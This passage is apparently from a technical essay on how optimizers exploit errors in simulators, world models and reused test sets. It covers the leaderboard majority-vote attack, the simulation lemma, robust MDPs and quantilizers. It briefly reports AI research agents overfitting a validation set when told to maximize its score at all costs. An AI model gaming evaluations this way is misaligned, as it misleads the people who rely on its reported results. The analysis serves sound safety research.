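If the simulator's errors are new every morning, the optimizer can't learn where they lie from its record of past winners. When the program runs the simulator again, yesterday's winner gets a new error that averages zero, so it counts as an eleventh candidate and raises the overestimate only from 1.54σ to 1.59σ. If the program instead compares today's plans with saved scores, the old errors remain, and the best of a thousand is again 3.24σ too high. Using the same random seed every morning has the same effect, because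 either practice turns independent error into shared error.

A record also helps the program find plans that really are good. If true values vary as much as the errors, the best-looking of a thousand plans is 2.3σ better than average and overrated by 2.3σ. For the best-looking of ten, both figures are 1.1σ. But with the simulator bug that adds 500 orders to one plan in a thousand, error makes up much more of the apparent advantage. Without a record, the program adopts such a plan on about one morning in the season and doesn't keep it for the next. With a record, it keeps the plan once it has found it, and uses one on an average of 37 of the 100 days.

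### Training a policy against a frozen model

Reinforcement learning inside a world model carries out the same kind of search. The policy, usually a neural network whose parameters determine the action in each situation, acts inside the world model for a while. The model scores the results, and the training algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make actions with better scores more likely. The next round starts from the changed policy, so the parameters serve as the record and still contain behaviour that earned a high score many updates ago, deservedly or not. If nobody changes the world model, every update can build on errors that earlier updates found.

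*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm that weights each simulated run by its score instead of keeping only the best run. If the errors in the scores are independent from run to run and have mean zero, the updates still point in the right direction on average, and averaging over more runs reduces the added scatter. A systematic error that favours some behaviours over others changes the average direction, and adding more runs does not correct it.

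A planner that searches anew at each step has less opportunity to accumulate errors than a policy that learns from imagined experience. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that planning uses a prediction to select the immediate action, while learning from imagined experience passes the prediction's error on through the policy's updates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that looks a short way ahead and replans at every step. Its predicted and actual returns differed little on the one task checked.

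### Testing many classifiers on one dataset

The best-understood theory of such a search comes from the reuse of test sets. A test set, or holdout, consists of n labelled examples not used in training. The share that a classifier gets right estimates its accuracy on new examples, with a sampling error because the n examples may happen to suit that classifier. If people drew new examples for every test, the errors would be independent. In practice they use the same examples for years, so a classifier has the same error every time it is scored. The test set corresponds to the world model, and each classifier scored on it, called a query, corresponds to a plan.

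For one classifier chosen before anybody looks at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality says that the sampling error exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k such classifiers, the probability that at least one error exceeds ε is at most k times that. Setting the result equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

so the best score can be too high by something like √(log k/n). This is the same slow growth as that of m(n). With 4,000 examples, the score of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. The best of 1,000 such classifiers scores 52.6 percent on average, although its true accuracy is 50.

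Multiplying by k fails when later classifiers depend on earlier scores. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that a classifier is safe to test on a dataset that had no influence on it, but after the first score the dataset influences every later choice. A valid bound must therefore cover every classifier the analyst could have tested. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so after k rounds there can be about (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ such classifiers. The logarithm of this number is roughly k log n, and replacing log k with it in the formula gives an error of about √(k/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

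*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches this rate. The hidden labels are zeros and ones, and the attacker knows nothing about them.

1. The attacker submits k lists of n coin flips as predictions.
2. The leaderboard returns the score of each list.
3. The attacker throws away every list that scored below 50 percent, which is about half of them.
4. For each example, the attacker takes the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submits the result.

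A list that survives step 3 has been slightly lucky, so on average it is right on each example with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, which is 50.6 percent for n = 4,000. About k/2 lists have this small advantage, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. For any one example, the correct label's expected lead in the vote grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter of the vote grows only in proportion to √k. The vote is therefore right with probability Φ(√(k/(πn))), which is approximately 1/2 + 0.23√(k/n) when k is well below n.

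| Random lists submitted | Average score of the best list | Average score of the vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

The attack needs only one round of feedback because only its last submission depends on any score. It gains so much because it combines many small errors instead of searching for one large one.

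A planner can do the same to a simulator. Suppose a warehouse plan has 100 yes-or-no settings that have no effect in the real warehouse. For each setting, the simulator adds a small error in one position and subtracts it in the other, and these errors have a standard deviation of 2 orders. The error of a whole plan has a standard deviation of 20 orders, so the simulator overestimates the best-scoring of 1,000 random plans by about 65 orders. If the simulator has no noise, the planner can instead run one plan, change its settings one at a time, and find the better-scoring position of every setting in 101 runs. The simulator overestimates the plan that combines those positions by about 160 orders.

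### Giving the analyst less information

Dwork and colleagues prove that the error depends on how much the analyst learns about the holdout set, not on how many questions the analyst asks. If all earlier answers fit into b bits, they can lead to at most 2ᵇ different next analyses, so the error grows like √(b/n), where n is the number of examples in the holdout set. Their algorithm Thresholdout uses a related idea and compares a classifier's result on the training data with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation, and otherwise the holdout result with added noise. The number of safe queries can then be exponential in n, provided that the analyst overfits at most about n² times.

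Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin η, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η improvements, and describing them takes about log(k)/η bits. The sampling error is therefore about √(log(k)/(ηn)), and the margin adds another η. These two terms are equal when η is about (log(k)/n)^(1/3), and the Ladder's total error is of the same order. The voting attack achieves little against the Ladder because few random lists set a record and the attacker learns nothing about the others.

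According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), an attacker with unlimited accounts can get around this protection by using a new account for each submission, which reveals every score. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would also take about a million examples. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who notes which submission caused each jump in the published score, keeps the feature responsible, and searches for the next one.

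### Why real benchmarks have held up

Ordinary researchers' results look much better than the worst case, in which the submissions are coin flips. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. Newer classifiers tended to lose less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of adaptation to the old pictures were the cause. Each point gained on the old test set went with 1.7 points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder.

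Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, usually divides each test set at random, so a difference in pictures can't explain its results. The public part gives the scores shown during the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions and found little adaptive overfitting, typically less than one percentage point even among the top submissions. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets, or a public part that differed systematically from the private one.

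*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial explanation. Pairs of classifiers from a set of 66 ImageNet models were on average both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the pictures, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Classifiers that make the same mistakes also have nearly the same sampling error, so most of it cancels when their scores are compared. For two equally accurate classifiers, the variance of the difference in scores is proportional to the share of pictures on which only one is right. That share was 15 percent instead of 38 percent, so the variance is about 39 percent of what independent mistakes would produce, which corresponds to a correlation *r* of about 0.6 between options. There is also little error to find, because with 50,000 pictures the sampling error of one classifier has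 a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) support this picture for ordinary tuning in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose the settings by test score. The scores rose measurably, but in 20 of 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark the rise was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings stayed nearly the same. However, each search in the main experiment compared 30 settings drawn at random. Because these queries were fixed in advance, the experiment provides little evidence about the faster growth under adaptive queries.

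Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested adaptive search with AI agents that design and train models. One agent improved a model using scores on a validation set, a holdout for choosing between models. A second agent had no access to that set but could largely match the result using a 32-token description of the first agent's strategy. A description that short can't carry many of the validation set's chance patterns, which fits the argument about bits. But agents that were given the validation data itself and told to maximize the score at all costs reliably overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10 percent better than their result on fresh data.

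*AIRA_2* (2026) attributes part of the weakness of AI research agents to using one validation set both to search and to make the final selection. It cites experiments in which selecting by test score instead of validation score raised the rate of competition medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from picking solutions that scored well on the test set by luck, so the gain overstates the harm from reusing the validation set.

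Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, question whether the Ladder explains the good track record of benchmarks that report many scores per model. With a single ranking, the Ladder reveals information only when a submission sets a new record, but with many criteria, far more submissions can be the best under some weighting, so the guarantee needs a much larger test set. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in an average of 49 percent of trials. This rose to 95 percent when the leaderboard released the scores on each task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

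### How far the comparison with world models holds

Adaptive search finds errors in a test set and a world model in the same way, but most of the reasons benchmarks have held up are weaker for a world model. On a test set of n randomly sampled examples, the measured accuracy of any classifier chosen without looking at the set has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). A world model's error has no such limit. As *Deep SPI* (2025) points out, a learned model is only guaranteed to be accurate on average over its training data. It can be badly wrong about situations that are rare in the data with almost no effect on its measured loss. A search that moves away from the data can therefore find both more errors and larger ones. The minority of Kaggle competitions in which the public and private data differed systematically is probably a better comparison for a world model than the rest.

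Querying a world model also takes little compute, and the optimizer is told to maximize the score, the same instruction that made Bertran and colleagues' agents overfit. A model that predicts whole outcomes gives feedback at least as rich as the task-by-task scores in Allouah and Duchi's attack. The world model could report only clear improvements, as the Ladder does. The optimizer would then learn less about the model's errors, but each plan would keep the errors it already had.

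Two successive versions of a policy act almost alike, so most of the model's error is the same for both and cancels when we compare them. But over thousands of updates, the small differences that don't cancel can all point in the same direction.

### Learning about the error from real outcomes

A shared error recurs, so the people who run the system can measure it too. Each time the program carries out a plan, the difference between the predicted and the real result is a noisy measurement of the error. Let the error have variance V beforehand and let the noise in each outcome have variance N. For normal distributions, the reciprocals of the variances add, so after m outcomes the remaining variance is

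1/(1/V + m/N)

With V = 1 and N = 4, one outcome reduces the variance to 0.8, four reduce it to 0.5, and twenty reduce it to about 0.17. In the warehouse, the error for a kind of plan has a variance of 300. If daily luck has a variance of 1,200 and the constant offset has already been removed, twenty days with that kind of plan reduce the error variance to 50, and the standard deviation falls from about 17 orders to about 7.

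In the example of ten equally good kinds of plan with recurring errors, the program could keep using the kind it chose first and, after t outcomes, lower its prediction by t/(t + 4) of the average shortfall. The expected overestimate would then fall from 1.54σ on the first day to 0.26σ after twenty outcomes. The expected total over 100 days would be about 21σ, compared with 154σ without correction.

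An optimizer can't predict the next fresh error from past outcomes. If the chosen plans ship an average of 31 fewer orders than predicted, a manager can correct the forecast by subtracting 31 from every prediction, but the same plan will still rank highest.

Correction through feedback depends on three conditions. The first is that someone observes the outcomes of the plans whose ratings need correcting. The program gets outcomes only for the plans it chooses, and those are plans that the simulator overrates. When a correction lowers the rating of one kind of plan, the program may switch to the next overrated kind, which the manager then has to correct as well. The program may never try a kind of plan that the simulator underrates, so that error can last indefinitely.

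The harm must also become visible in time. If the results in the example above arrive 30 days late, the total overestimate is about 65σ instead of 21σ. Rare harm is harder to detect. A kind of plan that causes an accident on one day in a hundred has an 82 percent chance of going twenty days without one, and its record then looks the same as a safe plan's.

Finally, someone has to update the model with real outcomes. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested this in a computer game between two teams of five heroes. The original world model was well calibrated on its own training data, but it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as really fell in games played by the policy trained inside it. After retraining on the policy's real games, its prediction was within 16 percent of the real number, measured on games that none of the models had trained on. With the policy's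 training method held fixed, using the retrained model raised the share of real games won from the favoured side by 9.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 3.5 to 14.7). *Rollback* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a model that predicts video. Updating it on the policy's real episodes lowered its average image error from 19.52 to 12.96, but the error was measured on episodes included in the new training data, which overstates the improvement.

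Retraining also has to keep up with the search. Kieto's system produced a new world model about every seven minutes, while the policy trained at around 135,000 simulated steps a second, or more than 50 million steps for each version of the model. Despite this retraining, the policy's results in real games collapsed repeatedly. Kieto stopped the collapses by adding a penalty for moving away from the policy that had done best in those games.

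## What changes when each decision sets up the next?

So far, every morning in the warehouse has started from the same position, whatever the program chose the day before. But many decisions change the starting point for the next one. A robot's next movement starts where its last one ended, and orders that Monday's plan leaves unshipped are still waiting on Tuesday. The world model then has to predict a sequence of states, each from the one it predicted before, so an error at one step carries over into all the later ones.

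### Drift

Suppose a robot drives 100 steps down a straight aisle. Each step is 0.1 metres longer or 0.1 metres shorter than the simulator predicts, with equal probability. If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the robot's final position has a standard deviation of 1 metre around the prediction. If the cause is a worn wheel, the error has the same sign at every step and the robot ends up 10 metres from the predicted spot. (These are the two extremes of the variance formula for forecasts that don't affect a choice.)

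The difference is much larger for accidents. If a wall stands 5 metres beyond the target, the robot has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending up at least that far out with independent errors. With the worn wheel, the chance is 1 in 2, because the wheel is as likely to make the steps too long as too short.

In this example each deviation stays the same size until the end, but in other systems deviations shrink or grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor and then adds a new error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

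| Factor per step | Spread after 100 steps, independent errors | Spread after 100 steps, same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 41 | 261 |

With a factor of 1.05, independent errors alone make a long forecast worthless. With a factor of 0.95, the spread stays bounded for both kinds of error, but the effect of the recurring error is still about six times as large.

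A planner can limit drift by measuring the robot's position and planning again from there. If it does this every 10 steps, each prediction has a spread of only 0.32 metres with independent errors and 1 metre with the worn wheel. The worn wheel still causes an error in the same direction in each new prediction.

When decisions are linked, the harm from overestimation can also grow faster than the total overestimate. Suppose the warehouse accepts as many orders each morning as the simulator predicts for the chosen plan. The program overestimates that plan by 31 orders a day on average, so after 100 days about 3,080 orders are waiting, more than three days' work. The daily backlogs add up to about 155,000 order-days of delay. A season twice as long would have twice the final backlog but about four times the total delay. As before, these averages are nearly the same for independent and shared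 errors.

### The simulation lemma

Theorists usually describe linked decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The simulation lemma puts an upper bound on the error in a model's prediction of a policy's total reward when the model is slightly wrong about each step.

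For example, suppose we count the days the main conveyor runs in a 100-day season. The conveyor never breaks in the simulator, but in reality it has a 1 percent chance of breaking each night, and nobody can repair it before the season ends. The simulator predicts 100 days of operation, but the expected number is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63.4. An error of one percentage point in the nightly chance of a breakdown makes the forecast 36.6 days too high.

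One can bound such errors by starting from the simulator's forecast and replacing simulated days with real ones, one at a time from the beginning. Each replacement changes the forecast only through the error in that day's prediction. If the simulator assigns at most 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next state, each replacement changes the forecast by at most 1 percent of the days that remain. The total change is therefore at most 0.01 × (99 + 98 + … + 1) = 49.5 days. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states the lemma in this form, as a sum of expected one-step errors along the real trajectory. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer season contains more errors and each can affect more days.

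The original version, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, uses a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, so that each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it as

error in value ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε_R is the largest error in an expected reward. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all next states. Since 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, the effect of reward errors grows linearly with the horizon and the effect of transition errors grows quadratically.

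This bound can exceed any possible error. With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.1 it is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the proof, which lets the model misplace another 5 percent of the probability at every step, even after all of it has gone astray. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. This gives

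error in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

or 83 in the same example. They prove that no smaller bound is possible, using a pair of models that works much like the conveyor.

Both bounds hold whether the one-step errors are independent, shared or a mixture, because they count every error at its full size, as if all the errors pushed the forecast in the same direction. For the same reason, the bounds are no smaller when most of the errors would cancel.

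The bounds also hold for every policy, including the one a planner picks for its high score. Lobel and Parr show that the regret from planning in the wrong model is at most twice the bound. But ε_T must cover every state a policy might reach, including states that are rare in the training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error over the training data and adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. This term is large when a planner's search for high scores has taken it far from the data.

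### How PETS samples its models

To estimate how uncertain its forecast is, a planner has to simulate the model's errors, which requires an assumption about whether they recur. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) makes this assumption an explicit option in its planner, PETS.

1. It trains five neural networks on the recorded movements. Each network gets its own random resample of the data and predicts a probability distribution for the next state.
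2. It draws many candidate sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, it starts 20 simulated copies of the system, called particles, in the present state. At each step, one of the five networks moves each particle to a randomly drawn next state.
4. It scores the sequence by the average reward over the particles, then draws new candidates that resemble the best ones.
5. After several rounds it carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again.

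In the variant TS1, every particle gets a newly drawn network at every step. In TS∞, every particle keeps one network for the whole simulated run. If the networks disagree about the length of a robot's step with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, then over 100 steps the particles spread out by about 1 metre under TS1 and 10 metres under TS∞. Chua and colleagues point out that TS∞ matches the assumption that the real system follows one unchanging rule. It also lets them separate two sources of spread. Particles with the same network differ because of chance in the system, while the averages for different networks differ because the data leave the rule uncertain. (Neither variant can represent an error that all five networks share.)

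In their experiments on four simulated control tasks, the type of model mattered much more than how uncertainty was carried forward. Ensembles of networks that predict distributions did best, and single networks that predict only one outcome did worst. More elaborate ways of carrying uncertainty forward brought only minor improvements.

That result is little evidence about safety. PETS ranks action sequences by average reward, so a wider spread changes the ranking only where it changes the average. It also replans after every action, which stops most drift before it builds up. A system that had to keep the probability of a collision below a limit would depend on the tail of the distribution, where TS1 and TS∞ differ most.

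*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (Fang, Du and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the type of error matters in learned world models. It studies errors in the compressed description of the state that these models use. Modest errors without a systematic direction can help, because training with them tends to produce a model that is less sensitive to disturbances. Errors with a systematic direction add a bias that can make training unstable and that builds up over long predictions. Fang and colleagues therefore penalize models in which a small change in one state causes a large change in the next, which lowers the factor per step in the table above. They report more accurate long predictions with the penalty, although their theory covers only very small errors. If the real system magnifies small deviations, the penalty could also make the model's predictions too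 stable.

### Gaussian-process forecasts

Engineers use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, to learn a system's behaviour from limited data. For any state, a Gaussian process gives an expected next state and a measure of uncertainty. It also specifies how strongly the function's values at any two states are correlated. When the correlation is strong, knowing the error in one prediction helps a lot in estimating the error in the next.

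Planners often drop this last piece of information. At each step, they compute the spread of the next state from that of the current one and add the function's uncertainty as if the function had been drawn again. PILCO, a well-known planner based on Gaussian processes, works this way. But the system follows one unknown function throughout, so successive errors come from the same source. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, describe the shortcut as setting all the covariances between different steps to zero.

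They illustrate the effect with a system in which

next state = 0.95 × present state + θ + noise

where θ is the unknown part of the function. In one version θ is a constant offset, and in the other it changes at every step. At any single step the two versions have the same mean and variance, so the usual method gives the same forecast for both. But when Hewing and colleagues simulated 20,000 trajectories of each, the constant offset produced a much wider spread. If θ and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the long-run spread is 20 with a constant θ and 4.5 with a changing one. The usual method gives 4.5 either way.

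In their other example, the unknown part is in the factor, which is 0.95 + θ. Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 0.05. If θ is constant, there is a 16 percent chance that the factor exceeds 1 and every deviation grows without limit. If θ changes independently at every step, the average squared deviation is multiplied by 0.905 each time, apart from the added noise. A planner that assumes independence would therefore predict that deviations die out, and miss the 16 percent chance that the system is unstable.

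Hewing and colleagues offer three ways to keep the correlations:

- Drawing each simulated step conditional on all the earlier draws in the same run gives exact samples, but the computing time grows with the cube of the horizon.
- Drawing one approximate function at the start and using it for the whole run takes time proportional to the horizon. Ten building-block functions were enough in their examples, but complex problems typically need hundreds or thousands. This is the same idea as TS∞.
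- Approximating the system by straight lines and keeping the full table of covariances takes time proportional to the square of the horizon. This was almost perfect for the constant offset but badly off for the unknown factor.

### Interval Markov chains

People who formally verify systems face the same choice when they don't know a probability exactly. An interval Markov chain gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, and the verifier computes the highest and lowest probability of some event that these ranges allow. The answer can depend on whether the unknown probability is fixed once or may change at every step. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, call these the once-and-for-all and at-every-step semantics. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov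 Chains* (2018) calls the model an uncertain Markov chain when the probabilities are chosen once and an interval Markov decision process when they are chosen at every step.

Suppose a switch on a conveyor sends each pallet left with probability p and right otherwise, and p is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A delivery succeeds if the first pallet goes left and the second goes right. If p is the same for both pallets, the probability of success is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.24 at either end of the range, so it must lie between 0.24 and 0.25. If p can change between the pallets, the probability of success can be as low as 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 or as high as 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36.

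The extra width comes from combinations that a fixed p rules out, such as a switch that favours the right for the first pallet and the left for the second. If both pallets had to go left, the probability would be p² for a fixed p, and the range would be 0.16 to 0.36 whether p is fixed or can change. Letting p change therefore makes the answer looser only when the worst value of p differs between steps.

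Bart and colleagues prove that the two semantics always agree on one common kind of question, the highest and lowest probabilities of *ever reaching* a given state. This result doesn't apply directly to the switch example, because success there depends on the order in which two things happen at the same switch. To turn it into a question about reaching a state, the verifier has to represent the switch twice, once before the first pallet and once after it. An ordinary interval Markov chain then gives each copy its own range, which produces 0.16 to 0.36 even under the once-and-for-all semantics. To get 0.24 to 0.25, the verifier has to add the constraint that both copies have the same p.

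Parametric Markov chains can express this because the same parameter may appear in several transitions, but sharing parameters makes the chains harder to analyse. Existing tools compute the probability of an event as a formula in the parameters and then search for its extremes. Bart and colleagues note that this is practical only for a small number of parameters. By contrast, *Probabilistic Timed Automata with One Clock and Initialised Clock-Dependent Probabilities* (2020), which uses the at-every-step semantics, relies on algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the chain.

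### Rectangular uncertainty sets

A robust Markov decision process adds a choice of actions. The planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, and it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward. This is like a game in which an adversary, usually called nature, picks probabilities from the set to minimize the planner's reward.

How freely nature can choose the probabilities depends on which choices the set links. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls a set (s,a)-rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities for each action in each state separately. In an s-rectangular set, the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but choices in different states are independent. A set that also links choices across states is non-rectangular.

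For example, the warehouse can send its robots through either of two aisles each morning, and one of the two is blocked. A day is good if the robots take the open aisle.

| What nature may choose | Good days the program can guarantee in 100 |
|---|---|
| Whether each aisle is blocked, separately | 0 |
| Which one of the two is blocked, anew each morning | 50 on average |
| Which one of the two is blocked, once for the season | 99 |

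An (s,a)-rectangular set leaves out the fact that only one aisle is blocked, so nature can block both. An s-rectangular set keeps that fact, so the program can toss a coin each morning and be right half the time, as long as nature must choose which aisle to block before seeing the toss. Suilen and colleagues point out that work on s-rectangular sets often makes this assumption without saying so. If the blocked aisle never changes, one try shows which it is, and the program loses at most one day. If nature could instead set a 50 percent chance of blockage for each aisle each morning, the program would have nothing to learn and would again be guaranteed to be right only half the time.

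A policy that can't learn gains nothing from the blockage staying the same. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's 2005 result that a policy's worst-case value is never higher when nature may choose again at each visit than when it must choose once, and that the two values are equal if the policy depends only on the present state. Suilen and colleagues add that with (s,a)-rectangular sets, the best achievable reward is also the same in both cases.

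The main advantage of rectangular sets is that they are easy to compute with. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that the planner can adapt the standard methods for ordinary decision processes. It estimates the value of each state, finds the worst case for each state separately, updates the values and repeats until they settle.

With a non-rectangular uncertainty set, the worst case in one state can rule out the worst case in another, so the planner can't treat the states separately. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains an example where a single unknown p affects two states. The worst value is p = 1 in one state and p = 0 in the other, so a planner that assumed both would be preparing for a world that can't exist.

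### A budget for errors

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, propose a compromise. Every state has nominal parameters, which are the planner's best estimates, and a set of possible deviations. The parameters may deviate from these estimates at most D times in total. With D = 0 the planner trusts its model completely, and with the largest possible D the problem reduces to the rectangular case.

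How hard this is to compute depends on when nature chooses. If nature has to fix in advance which states deviate, the problem is NP-hard even when each state's possible parameters form a single line segment, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. If only the rewards are uncertain, the planner can solve the problem in polynomial time. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves that when transitions are uncertain and the planner can't randomize, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which theorists believe is harder still.

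The problem becomes much easier if nature may decide as it goes along and the planner notices every deviation after it has happened. The planner can then add the remaining budget d to its description of the state and work backward from the last day. The value of a state is

value(state, d) = max over actions of min(value if nature doesn't deviate and keeps d, value if nature deviates and keeps d − 1)

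When no budget is left, only the first term in the minimum applies. Computing time is proportional to D, so a budget of ten takes roughly ten times as long as a budget of one.

Mannor and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. On a normal day about 10 customers come, and on a rush day 20 come at once. When the budget was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as the best policy based on knowing how often rushes occur. Policies designed for no rushes, or for a rush every day, earned less.

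However, rushes in that simulation occurred independently from day to day, and the method's probabilistic guarantee also requires independence. If each of 100 days independently has a 10 percent chance of a deviation, then by the method's formula a budget of 22 is enough with at least 99 percent probability. But suppose instead that the model has a 10 percent chance of being wrong on all 100 days, and otherwise is wrong on none. The expected number of deviations is still 10, but the probability that the budget is too small is now 10 percent rather than at most 1 percent.

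The efficient version also requires someone to notice each deviation. That is reasonable for a storm or a rush of customers, but less so for a fault in a world model, which may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

### Worst-case errors and random errors

Letting nature choose each error separately affects a safety estimate very differently from assuming that errors are random and independent, even though both ignore any link between steps. The robot with the 0.1-metre step errors shows this difference if it also makes a return trip.

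| Route | Distance off with a worn wheel | Standard deviation with independent errors | Largest distance if nature picks each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps out | 10 m | 1 m | 10 m |
| 50 steps out, 50 back | 0 m | 1 m | 10 m |

A wheel that makes every step too long does so on the way out and on the way back, so the robot ends up exactly where it should. The worst-case figure of 10 metres allows for outward steps that are too long and return steps that are too short, which no single wheel would produce. The figure is therefore very loose for this route, but it is never too low. A planner that used it might keep the robot out of an aisle it could safely use.

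Assuming independent errors gives 1 metre for both routes. That is too cautious for the return trip and far too optimistic for the one-way trip, where it puts the chance of reaching the wall at 1 in 3.5 million when it is really 1 in 2. A forecast that redraws the model's error at every step, as TS1 and the usual Gaussian-process method do, can therefore be unsafe even if it describes the uncertainty of each step perfectly.

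A worst-case score also protects against the optimizer's curse. If the uncertainty set contains the real system, the score is a lower limit on the true value of every policy, so picking the policy with the highest score can't make that score too high. An average over simulated errors gives no such protection. The guarantee can fail if the set doesn't contain the real system. For example, if every set of probabilities in it wrongly allows robots to pass each other in the narrow aisles, the worst-case score will still be too high for plans that use those aisles.

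## Do limits set for each decision hold over a long run?

A worst-case score protects only against errors that someone included in the uncertainty set. When a model's errors are unknown, a planner can instead limit how far its choices depart from what people normally do. Such a limit usually applies to one decision at a time. It still works over a long run if the harm from separate decisions simply adds up, but it can fail completely if harm comes from a combination of decisions.

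### The quantilizer's guarantee for one decision

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, announced in MIRI's *New paper*. A quantilizer draws an action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, in proportion to the actions' base probabilities. The fraction q is a share of the distribution's probability, not of the number of actions. If several actions tie at the cutoff, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

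Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action well inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, an action below the cutoff has Q(a) = 0, and an action at the cutoff is in between. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, some harm that the predicted value leaves out and that is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

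expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost under D

If people take a harmful action once in a thousand decisions, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in a hundred.

The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the bound holds even if the model ranks the most harmful actions first. Even an optimizer that has learned over months where the model is wrong can take the harmful action at most 1 percent of the time, as long as the base distribution stays the same.

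Choosing the best of n random draws from the base distribution has a similar guarantee. An action a can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, which happens with probability at most n × D(a). If the warehouse program draws its ten plans each morning from what managers normally do, it picks a harmful plan at most ten times as often as they do. But if it saves old plans and can still choose them, it has a thousand to choose from by the hundredth morning, and the factor rises to 1,000.

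No rule with the same guarantee has a higher average predicted value than the quantilizer. If a rule takes some action a with probability above D(a)/q, the guarantee fails when all the hidden cost is on that action, so every rule with the guarantee must stay within this cap. The quantilizer gets the most predicted value possible under the cap by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability, working down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1.

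### Errors in both directions

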